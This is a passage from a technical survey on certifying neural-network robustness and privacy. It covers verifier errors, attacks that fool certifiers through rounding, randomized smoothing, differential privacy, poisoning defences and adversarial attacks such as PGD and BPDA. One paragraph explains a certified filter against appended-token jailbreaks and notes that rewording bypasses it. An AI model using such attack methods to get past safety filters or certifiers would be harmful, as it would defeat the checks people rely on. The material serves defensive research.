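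The increase in the right-hand column consists entirely of claimed proofs that newly accepted counterexamples contradicted. Some of these proofs may be correct because, as Ladner and colleagues point out, a property can be true as written but false once a tolerance relaxes it. For 2026 the organisers therefore let a counterexample overturn a proof only if it satisfied the original specification exactly, in one fixed software environment. Under this rule α,β-CROWN had one error, nnenum had 58, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, an early version of a new tool, had 955. These totals include both false proofs, which could get a network approved when it violates the property, and unsupported claims of a violation, which would only delay approval of a network that satisfies it.

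The competition can also miss false proofs, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and notice an error only when another tool produces a counterexample. False proofs are especially hard to detect in the vision transformer benchmark, because its proposers removed the cases in which an attack had succeeded. A tool that declared every remaining case robust would seldom be caught. Another benchmark uses the 3-SAT encoding described earlier to create 50 problems with a solution and 50 without, so the organisers know all 100 answers in advance.

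### A certifier small enough to verify

One remedy is to prove the checking program itself correct. This is very laborious for a tool like α,β-CROWN, but feasible for a simpler method based on Lipschitz constants. Here ε is the straight-line distance between two inputs, not the largest change to a single pixel. Let m be the gap between the winning score and another class's score, and let L be a limit on how fast that gap can change as the input moves. The answer is robust if, for every other class:

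m > L · ε.

The certifier computes L from the weights by taking the largest factor by which each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, and multiplying these factors. It does this once per network, and each check then takes milliseconds. But a single L for the whole input space usually overestimates by too much how far the output can change near a particular input.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a certifier written in Dafny, a language whose tools check a program against its specification. While developing it, Tobler, Syeda and Murray found faults in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues, which could calculate L wrongly when a layer had very small weights. To exploit this, they repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour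 essentially unchanged. The old certifier then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at a distance of 1.58, but they found successful attacks on 8,682 of the images it had certified. The old certifier also certified any answer in which all the scores were equal, at any distance.

The Dafny proof still relied on the assumption that the network runs in real arithmetic, and Murray showed that an attacker can exploit this. The attack adds a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracts the effect again in the output layer. In real arithmetic, the two changes cancel almost perfectly. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding such a large value to a small one rounds away the small one's last digits. The altered digit classifier kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the verified certifier passed 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of them, Murray found a permitted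 change to the image that altered the classifier's answer. The same method refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%, on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Since the search was incomplete, the true number of false certificates may be higher for both classifiers.

Murray's own certifier closes this gap with an extra term D, a limit on how far rounding can move the score gap anywhere within the distance ε:

m > L · ε + D.

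The method certifies nothing on the tampered networks at the usual distances. On the untampered digit classifier, the extra term reduces the certified share of test images only from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10 the share falls from 46.12% to 18.90%, but measuring the rounding in a 64-bit run before deployment raises it to 32.95%. At 16 bits, a common format for large models, the method certifies no images. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the Python program that applies it is unverified.

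Fixed-point arithmetic might avoid much of the problem. It stores every number as a whole multiple of one small step, so additions are exact in any order unless a total grows too large for the format. Multiplication still needs rounding, but the error has a known limit. Szász and his co-authors mention fixed-point arithmetic as a way to achieve soundness in practice, but they don't test it. It would suit small controllers, whose designers can choose the arithmetic along with the network.

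### Proofs that someone else can check

An assessor need not trust a large verifier if it supplies a proof that a small, separate program can check. In the first example in the section on mathematical proofs, adding two linear bounds proved that y never exceeds 1, which rules out any counterexample to y ≤ 1.5. The verifier has to supply only the bounds and the number each is multiplied by before adding, which is 1 in both cases. The checker confirms that the bounds are valid and repeats the addition in exact fractions. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) develops this approach for steps that verifiers commonly use.

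Proofs can be enormous in practice because branch-and-bound may produce a separate argument for every part of the input space. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for removing facts that the verifier derived but did not need. The best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but slowed the verifier by 7% to 20%. The VNN-COMP organisers do not yet require checkable proofs, but would like to eventually.

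A checked proof rules out a bug in the verifier, but it usually still describes a network that computes with exact real numbers rather than the deployed one. *TorchLean* (2026) narrows this gap by defining a network once in Lean, a proof assistant, and using that definition to run the network, bound its outputs and check certificates. The fast routines that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor remain unverified. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) links a property of a network to a proof about the physical system around it. It leaves importing the verifier's own proof to future work, so for now users have to trust the verifier's verdict.

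### What the specification leaves out

Even a proof that holds for the running program covers only the input changes in its specification. The traffic-sign certificate allows each pixel to shift by up to two brightness levels, but rain changes many pixels by much more. The classifier can also only choose among the sixty types of sign it knows, so it will mislabel any new type. A robustness proof for a picture of a new sign would establish that the network gives the same wrong answer to all similar pictures. There is no agreed formula that defines a harmful sentence.

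Engineers can widen a specification where they have a good mathematical description of what varies, but even in technical fields that description can be inexact. One VNN-COMP benchmark checks a network that predicts operating settings for a power grid as demand changes. Its proposers concede that the changes in demand they use do "not exactly match physical laws". VNN-LIB 2.0, the competition's new specification language, can express non-linear arithmetic and properties that involve several networks, which makes it easier to write down requirements that people already understand.

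### The case for "guaranteed safe AI"

Some researchers think the answer is to describe the environment as well as the network. Their proposal, often called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the environment responds to actions, a specification defines the acceptable outcomes, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI system's output meets the specification within the model. If M is the world model, S the set of acceptable outcomes and a the proposed plan, the verifier has to establish:

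P_M(outcome outside S, given a) ≤ p,

where p is the highest risk that the users will accept.

The advantage of this approach is that nobody has to verify the AI system that produced the plan. Even if no verifier can handle a particular language model, that model could design a small controller, and the proof would only have to cover the controller. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international statement of research aims, compares the possible benefit to the numerical safety standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors. It also acknowledges that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave.

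Critics doubt that anyone can write M and S for an open environment. A world model for city driving would have to include pedestrians, weather, worn tyres and people trying to fool the car, and the verifier cannot detect a factor that the model omits. If there is a probability q that the model is wrong in a way that matters, the total risk could be as high as p + q. With q at 1%, reducing p from one in a thousand to one in a billion lowers that upper limit only from 1.1% to about 1%. An attacker would also look for the situations that the model leaves out. This objection seems right for open environments, and improving the verifier would not resolve it.

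*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that, above some level of complexity, no fixed verifier can certify every safe case. Failing to certify some safe plans is inconvenient but not dangerous, and designers can choose plans that are simple enough to prove. The paper favours attaching a separate proof to each decision, which is close to the guaranteed safe AI approach.

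A possible reply to the main objection is to let the system learn its world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a model simple enough to analyse formally and correct it as they gain experience. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error of a learned model. The proposal is a research vision, though, and a model's error in new situations may differ from the error measured in familiar ones.

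The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple led. ARIA's original plan was for people to write and review world models and specifications with the help of AI assistants. Technical Area 2, a separate part of the programme, was to do the machine-learning research. ARIA's *Funded projects* now lists that area as cancelled. In an interview published on 28 November, ARIA (2025) explained that it would probably not have selected any team for the area's second phase. It now expected advances in general AI models to supply many of the necessary capabilities soon. The cancellation is poor evidence for or against guaranteed safe AI, since ARIA stopped before funding the main research phase.

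Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, and the programme is concentrating on mathematical tools and their use in cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* still includes balancing energy grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials among its longer-term aims. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because much of the environment is software. The rules of a programming language can serve as most of the world model, and a verifier can use "this program never reads memory outside its own area" as a specification.

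## Guarantees from random sampling and added noise

Random testing only requires running the system, so it can give statistical guarantees for networks far too large to verify exactly. These guarantees hold with a stated probability rather than with certainty, and they depend on how the assessor chose the inputs.

### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose that a system fails each test with probability q and that the tests are independent. The chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − q)^n. To get an upper bound at 95% confidence, the assessor finds the failure rate at which such a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

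(1 − q)^n = 0.05, which gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation uses ln(1 − q) ≈ −q, which is accurate for small q, and ln(20) ≈ 3. So 3,000 tests without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, because a worse system would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The probability that a system that passed is good enough also depends on how many of the submitted systems are bad, so it is not necessarily 95%.

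Failures raise the bound, to about 4.7/n after one and 6.3/n after two. For the 99% threshold in the traffic-sign certificate, an assessor could accept a system with no failures on 299 signs, or with up to four on 1,000. The assessor must fix the number of tests beforehand and count every attempt. A system with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, so a developer who runs 20 fresh sets of 3,000 has a 64% chance of passing at least one set.

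The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), and the upper bound on λ after T failure-free hours is about 3/T. Showing that a system meets a limit of one failure per billion hours, which is typical for the most critical functions of an airliner, therefore takes about 3 billion failure-free hours. To accumulate them, 1,000 copies would have to run day and night for about 340 years, with no update that changes their behaviour.

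All these figures assume that the test inputs are independent and resemble those the system will receive in use. Three thousand frames from one drive provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent scenes, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The assumption also fails under attack, because the attacker chooses the inputs. If one input in ten million fools the system, 3,000 random tests have a 0.03% chance of including such an input. But an attacker who finds one by searching can submit it repeatedly, and the system will fail each time.

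### Noise that the defender controls

Sampling can still give a guarantee against attack if the defender supplies the randomness. Randomized smoothing does this by adding noise to the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the version that most later work uses. For an image x with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the procedure is:

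1. Make many copies of x and add random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value in every copy.
2. Run an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, on a first batch of perhaps 100 copies, and note the class it returns most often.
3. Run it on a much larger second batch, and use the count to calculate a lower bound p on the probability of that class. The second batch has to be fresh, because the copies that picked the winner would flatter it.
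4. If p is above one half, report the class and a certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 1 for 0.84 and about 2 for 0.977. The smoothed classifier returns the most probable class under noise, and the theorem guarantees that its answer stays the same for every image within a straight-line distance R of x.

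The guarantee works because the noisy copies of x and the noisy copies of an attacked image x + δ form two overlapping clouds. Many noisy images could have come from either cloud, so a small δ cannot change the frequencies of the answers by much. Cohen and his co-authors worked out which base classifier would make the top class lose the most. It is one whose boundary between classes is flat and at right angles to δ, and for it the probability of the top class falls from p to

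Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ is the reverse of Φ⁻¹ and ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the formula for R. Every other base classifier does at least as well, so the theorem needs no knowledge of the network's size or structure.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and all 100,000 copies in the second batch get the same answer. At 99.9% confidence, the lower bound p solves p^100,000 = 0.001, so p is about 0.99993. The 3/n rule comes from the same calculation at a less strict confidence level. Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, so R is about 0.5 × 3.8 = 1.9.

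With these settings, R cannot exceed 1.9, which requires all 100,000 copies to get the same answer. The maximum is 1.6 with 10,000 copies and about 2.2 with a million. Raising σ increases the maximum but obscures more of the image. If 1% of the 100,000 copies get a different answer, R falls from 1.9 to about 1.1.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The base classifier must recognise images under heavy noise, which ordinary classifiers do badly. Cohen and his co-authors therefore trained theirs on noisy images. A later approach passes each noisy copy through a denoiser taken from an image generator before an ordinary classifier classifies it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) re-ran that method and added a second smoothed network that chooses a noise level for each image. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues,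 2025) trained a single model to handle the noise and classify in one pass.

The table gives results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with an R of at least that radius.

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images, 2019 | 67% | 49% | 37% | 19% |
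| Denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Denoiser, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 24.0% |
| Noise level chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |
| Single model for noisy images | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

A product has to be smoothed with particular settings, and a buyer should ask which. The first row uses the best σ for each radius, so no single classifier achieves all of its figures. Lei and his co-authors likewise fine-tuned a separate model for each noise level. The 0% in the second row results from the ceiling on the certifiable radius, since 10,000 copies at σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius of 2.

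Choosing the noise level for each image is meant to remove this trade-off. Sun and colleagues report relative gains of 8.6% to 17.1% over an earlier method of the same kind at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, but the fixed σ of 0.5 does better than their method at all of those radii. Lei and colleagues certified only 500 images, so their 64.0% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, and the best two results at radius 0.5 are indistinguishable. Accuracy at that radius has still clearly improved since 2019, though it is far below the 99% in the traffic-sign certificate.

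The radius is also small. According to Cohen and colleagues, a change of length 1.0 can alter one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. The traffic-sign certificate allows every pixel to shift by 2 levels. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 values), those shifts have a combined length of about 3.0, and the 2019 classifier had a certified accuracy of 12% at that radius. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, the combined length is only 0.43. Larger images stay recognisable under more noise, which partly offsets this difference.

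### What it costs to run

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds in 2019. Lei and colleagues timed several methods on a single newer graphics processor and found that they took from 6 seconds to 52 minutes per image. Their most accurate model took 1 minute 41 seconds, so certifying 500 images takes about 14 hours. These times are practical for an assessor but too slow for a car that has to react to a sign.

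A product that needs an answer but no radius can use fewer copies. Cohen and his co-authors got an answer from 100 copies in 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can force abstentions with a change slightly smaller than R by making the two leading classes almost equally frequent. Abstentions like these don't violate the certificate, so the system around the classifier needs a safe way to handle them.

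*RRISE* (2026) notes that sampling for every input makes smoothing certificates hard to deploy where response time matters, and several groups have tried to avoid it. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the network with a linear approximation around the image and calculates the effect of the noise from that. It reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. Its confidence interval covers the sampling error in the approximated distribution, but not the ways the noisy network may differ from its linear approximation. The certified radius is therefore only as reliable as the approximation, which is a weakness when an attacker can search for inputs where the approximation fails.

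### What a smoothing certificate leaves open

As with a proof, a certified answer can be stable and wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that picks the same class 75% of the time whatever the image. The classifier is useless, but every image gets a certificate. An image that an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate for the wrong class. They add that an attacker who can see the radii learns where not to search, and conclude that only people with trusted access to the model should see the radii.

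This objection is strong when someone treats a large radius as a sign that an incoming image is safe. It is much weaker for an assessment before sale, because the assessor knows the right label of each test image and certified accuracy includes only correct answers.

The theorem covers changes up to a certain length, but an attacker may rotate the image instead. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists extensions of smoothing to rotation, translation and more general transformations. Each extension needs its own noise and theorem. The paper's survey of earlier work also reports that smoothing shrinks the regions that belong to some classes, so accuracy can fall much more for one class than for another. A certificate based on average accuracy would not show this difference.

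### Carrying the idea over to text

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words, so text versions use other kinds of randomness. One hides each word with a probability of 90%, classifies many copies and takes the majority answer. If an attacker replaces k words, a copy is unaffected whenever all k are hidden, which has a probability of 0.9^k. For three words this is 73%, so at most 27% of the copies can change their answer. With two classes, the majority is then safe if the winning class had a probability above 77% before the attack. With seven replaced words, more than half of the copies can change, and no certificate is possible.

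The base classifier gets only a tenth of the words, which may be enough to judge whether a film review is favourable but is far too little for most questions put to a language model. The guarantee also covers replacements that reverse the meaning of the text, so the answer stays the same when it should change.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) took a related approach to jailbreaks in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Their program runs a safety filter on a prompt and on every version with up to d tokens removed from the end, and it rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker appends up to d tokens of gibberish to a harmful request, the filter still checks the original request as one of the shortened versions. With d = 20 and the language model Llama 2 as the filter, they reported a guaranteed detection rate of 92% for harmful prompts, and the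 program labelled 94% of harmless ones correctly. The guarantee does not hold if the attacker rewords the request, as people who write jailbreaks often do.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and guarantees a minimum probability that the set contains the right one. Suppose an engineer has 999 labelled images that played no part in training. For each image, the engineer computes a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The 950th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new image, the program returns every class whose score is at or below the threshold, and this set contains the correct class with at least 95% probability.

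The new image's score brings the total to 1,000. If it is equally likely to hold any rank among them, it has a 950 in 1,000 chance of being at or below the threshold. This argument holds whatever the quality of the classifier, but a poor classifier produces large sets, and a set of, say, forty possible traffic signs is of little use to a driver.

The argument depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the 1,000 images was equally likely. Independent draws from the same source satisfy it. Images from a later season or a different camera may not, and an attacker's image does not, because the attacker chose it for its high score. The 95% is also an average, so if nine images in ten show daylight and the sets are right for 98% of those, they could be right for only 68% of the night images and still meet the guarantee.

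Some researchers accept a similar averaged guarantee so that smoothing takes less computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses a proxy, calibrated once with 20,000 noise samples, to cut the number of network runs per input from 2,000 to 51. The method gives up the sound certificate for each input and only limits the error rate across inputs. That may suit a buyer who cares about the average, but probably not someone who fears a targeted attack on one particular input.

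### PROSAC: a hypothesis test under attack

An assessor can also attack every test image and apply a formal statistical test to the results, as in *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The risk is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack but incorrectly after it. The assessor declares the model safe only if the results would be sufficiently unlikely for a model whose risk is above a limit α. If the risk is above α, the chance of declaring the model safe is at most ζ.

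The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet images, with α set to 10% and ζ to 5%. Under the formula, a model passes if about 80 or fewer of the 1,000 attacks succeed. This threshold is 8% rather than 10% to allow for chance.

Attack programs have settings, such as the number and size of their steps, and a real attacker will use whichever work best. A model therefore has to pass the test at the most damaging combination of settings. Trying every combination is slow, so Feng and colleagues use a search method that concentrates on the most promising ones, and they make the pass mark stricter to allow for what the search may miss. They tested nine models. Larger models resisted attacks better than smaller ones of the same family. Models trained on attacked images resisted better still, but were less accurate on ordinary images.

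PROSAC's theorem covers one named attack program across a listed set of settings, with a fixed limit on the size of the change and a fixed way of measuring it. An adaptive attack is by definition not on that list, whereas smoothing covers every attack within its radius, including unknown ones. Lead author Chen Feng described PROSAC much more broadly in an interview, AIhub's *Provably safe certification for machine learning models under adversarial attacks* (2025), as a way to certify that a model can withstand "any kind of attack".

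PROSAC's definition of risk counts only images that the model gets right before the attack, so a model that is always wrong has zero risk and passes. A certificate based on this test should therefore also state the model's ordinary error rate. The test also does not limit the chance of failing a good model. With the error rate included, PROSAC is practical, because an assessor can run it on a large model without access to its internals, using attacks that need only the model's answers. Its result fits the attacker row of a certificate as long as that row names the attack.

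### Differential privacy

Noise can also protect the people whose records are in the training data. An attacker with access to a trained model may try to find out whether a particular person's record was used to train it, which is called membership inference. If the model was trained on the records of a hospital's cancer patients, learning that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the result. Let M be a randomised training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models:

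P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

With a small ε, training produces nearly the same range of models whether or not the record is in the training data, so an attacker learns little about the record by examining the model. δ allows this guarantee to fail slightly, and engineers usually set it far below one divided by the number of records.

The inequality limits how well an attacker can tell whether a record was in the data. The table shows these limits, ignoring δ. The second column is for an attacker who starts with even odds that the record was in the data. The third is for an attacker who wrongly identifies only 1% of absent records as present.

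| ε | Highest confidence the attacker can reach | Highest share of true members identified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

An ε of 8 therefore guarantees almost nothing, although known attacks are usually much less successful than these limits allow. The guarantee holds against attackers with unlimited computing power and any amount of background knowledge, so a new attack cannot invalidate it.

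To train a network this way, engineers calculate separately how each example would change the weights, shrink any change above a fixed size, sum the changes and add Gaussian noise to the total. They repeat this at every step and track the ε used so far. The shrinking limits how much one example can contribute and the noise hides that contribution, but both also remove information the model could have learned from.

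Google's VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, was trained from scratch with ε at most 2. It shows how much usefulness is lost to private training at the largest scale openly published by September 2025. Google judged it about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it answered about 11% of questions correctly, against about 40% for Google's non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size. The two models differ in other ways as well, but a loss of factual knowledge is expected because the method prevents a model from learning a fact that appears in a single document.

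The unit of protection matters as much as ε. For VaultGemma, that unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If information about a person appears in ten sequences, the guarantee for that person weakens to an ε of 20, which provides no meaningful protection. The guarantee is also a property of the training procedure, so an assessor cannot confirm ε from the finished weights and has to check the code, the noise generator and the record of the training run.

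### Voting against poisoned data

In principle, differential privacy also limits data poisoning, because it limits the influence of every training record, including poisoned ones. But this protection weakens quickly as the number of poisoned examples grows. At ε = 2, one poisoned example can multiply the probability of a bad outcome by up to 7.4, and ten can multiply it by up to 485 million.

Splitting the training data gives a more useful guarantee. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2021), Levine and Feizi assign each example to one of k separate parts by a fixed rule that depends only on the example's content. They train one model on each part and combine the models' predictions by vote. An inserted poisoned example lands in one part, so it can corrupt only one model and change only one vote.

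Suppose 50 models vote on an image, 38 for "stop" and 12 for "yield". Each poisoned example an attacker inserts can switch at most one vote from "stop" to "yield", which narrows the gap by two. After 12 insertions the vote is still at least 26 to 24 for "stop", so the answer is certified against any 12 insertions. If the attacker alters an existing example, the altered version may move to a different part of the training data, so a single change can affect two models and switch two votes.

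On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against nine inserted examples. Accuracy without an attack was only about 70%, because each of the 50 models learned from just 1,000 images. Handwritten digits are far easier to learn from a few examples, and on those they certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions.

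The guarantee requires that the models share nothing an attacker could have tampered with. Engineers today usually start from a model that someone else has trained on web data. If all 50 voting models start from the same one, anyone who poisoned its training data can influence every vote, and the certificate no longer holds. Training each voting model from scratch avoids this but is unrealistic for a language model, which needs far more data than a fiftieth of most collections. The method suits smaller classifiers whose developers collect their own data and can put a credible limit on how many examples an outsider could have inserted.

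## Attack experiments on image classifiers and other perception models

Most claims that an image classifier resists attack rest on experiments in which testers alter images to try to fool the model and count how many it still classifies correctly. As in verification, one successful attack disproves a claim of robustness, but the claim can still be false even if every attack tried has failed.

### Why small changes add up

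Consider a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that a positive total means "stop sign" and a negative one means "speed limit". An attacker who can change each value by at most ε lowers the total the most by subtracting ε where the weight is positive and adding it where the weight is negative. Every change then pushes in the same direction, and the total moves by:

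ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values. With an average absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the total moves by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Each value contributes only about 0.0003, but the combined change is enough to turn a total of 0.9 negative.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each value moves up or down by ε at random, the total typically moves by about 0.017, 55 times less. A classifier can therefore work well with a noisy camera and still fail against an attacker whose changes are no larger than the noise.

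A neural network is not linear, but its gradient shows how a small change to each pixel value would affect the result. The computer gets the gradient for all pixels in one backward pass through the network, as it does for the weights during training. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed the linear explanation and based an attack on it, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

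L is the loss, which measures how badly the model classifies image x, whose correct label is y. One network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The linear explanation is incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made of many linear pieces and found that an image and its altered version lie on different pieces. The networks were also less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Stronger attacks allow for this by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. The standard version, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats:

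x′ ← Proj( x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and Proj pulls any pixel value that has moved by more than ε back to the limit. An attacker who lacks the weights can run PGD on a similar model and hope that the resulting image transfers to the target, or search for an adversarial image using only the target's outputs.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training runs such an attack at each training step to produce its altered examples. In mathematical terms, it looks for weights θ that solve:

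min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner maximization looks for the permitted change to a training image that most increases the loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so developers approximate it with a few steps of PGD. If this search finds only weak attacks, the network may learn to resist only weak attacks.

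Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the usual ten-step search for adversarial examples makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. They trained their best network on 300 million artificial images, compared with the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set, and used more than 10^21 arithmetic operations.

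Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted formulas to results from networks and datasets of different sizes. The formulas predict that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% when each pixel value can shift by up to 8/255. People also scored around 90% in a small study, because some of the altered images no longer looked like their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy would take roughly 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. The estimate extrapolates over about nine orders of magnitude, so the figure deserves little trust, but it suggests that larger training runs alone won't solve the problem.

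### Leading results on the standard benchmark

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that tests all models with AutoAttack, a program that combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are improved forms of PGD, one looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the model's answer, and one searches at random without using gradients. A model gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four attacks.

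*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's results with the accuracy of ordinary classifiers, which papers on robustness rarely report. The table shows the most robust model in each category.

| Images | Permitted change | Best ordinary classifier, no attack | Most robust model, no attack | Most robust model, under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | 99.50% | 93.6% | 75.28% |
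| CIFAR-10 | Straight-line distance of 0.5 | 99.50% | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel value | 96.08% | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel value | 91.00% | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Adversarial training makes image classifiers more accurate under attack. An ordinary network on an early version of the RobustBench list classified 94.78% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without an attack and 0.00% under AutoAttack. A well-known adversarially trained network from 2018 scored 44% under attack, and the leader in late 2020 scored about 66%. Progress on the list seems to have slowed since then, as the newest model that Bunzel found there in July 2026 dated from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10 instead, but its score of 74% is close to the one in the table.

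The loss of ordinary accuracy is smaller than it appears in the table, because the best ordinary classifiers also have different designs. Where Bunzel could compare networks with identical designs, the average loss ranged from 4 to 14 percentage points across the four categories.

These empirical figures are upper limits on robustness, whereas certified figures are lower limits. At the same perturbation size of 8/255, the provably robust CIFAR-10 networks described earlier reached about 35% certified accuracy, compared with 75.28% here. Much of that gap comes from requiring a proof, but nobody knows how much comes from attacks that AutoAttack misses.

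### How published defences were broken

Many defences looked strong only because testers used unsuitable attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven made gradients useless to attackers without making the network robust. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, under the conditions the defences' developers had set. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven.

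Athalye and his co-authors worked around the useless gradients in three ways. Some defences process the image with a step that has no gradient, such as rounding. For these, they applied the real step when running the classifier but calculated the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged, a method they called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). For defences that transform the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Other defences use long chains of computation, which can make gradients vanish or explode, so they reformulated the search in terms of other variables.

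They also described symptoms that should make a tester distrust a good result:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attacker without the weights does better than one who has them.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.
- Raising the permitted change does not raise the attack's success rate, or the rate stays below 100% when there is no limit at all.

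An attacker with no limit on changes to the image can replace it entirely, so a success rate below 100% means that the attack is faulty. A 2019 checklist by Carlini and others added more rules, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises as designing attacks for the particular defence, using several different kinds and checking that each has run until it stops improving.

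Better rules for testing defences did not stop developers from overestimating them. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, compared with almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one below what its developers had claimed. Developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

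One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs survive, so the network's answers change abruptly and the gradient at any single point is misleading. The general remedy for misleading gradients is an attack that uses the model's scores instead. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for any of the thirteen, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried.

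In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. Plain adversarial training has held up much better. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack for the 2018 network mentioned above, and AutoAttack later reduced that only to 44%.

### Cleaning or rejecting suspicious images

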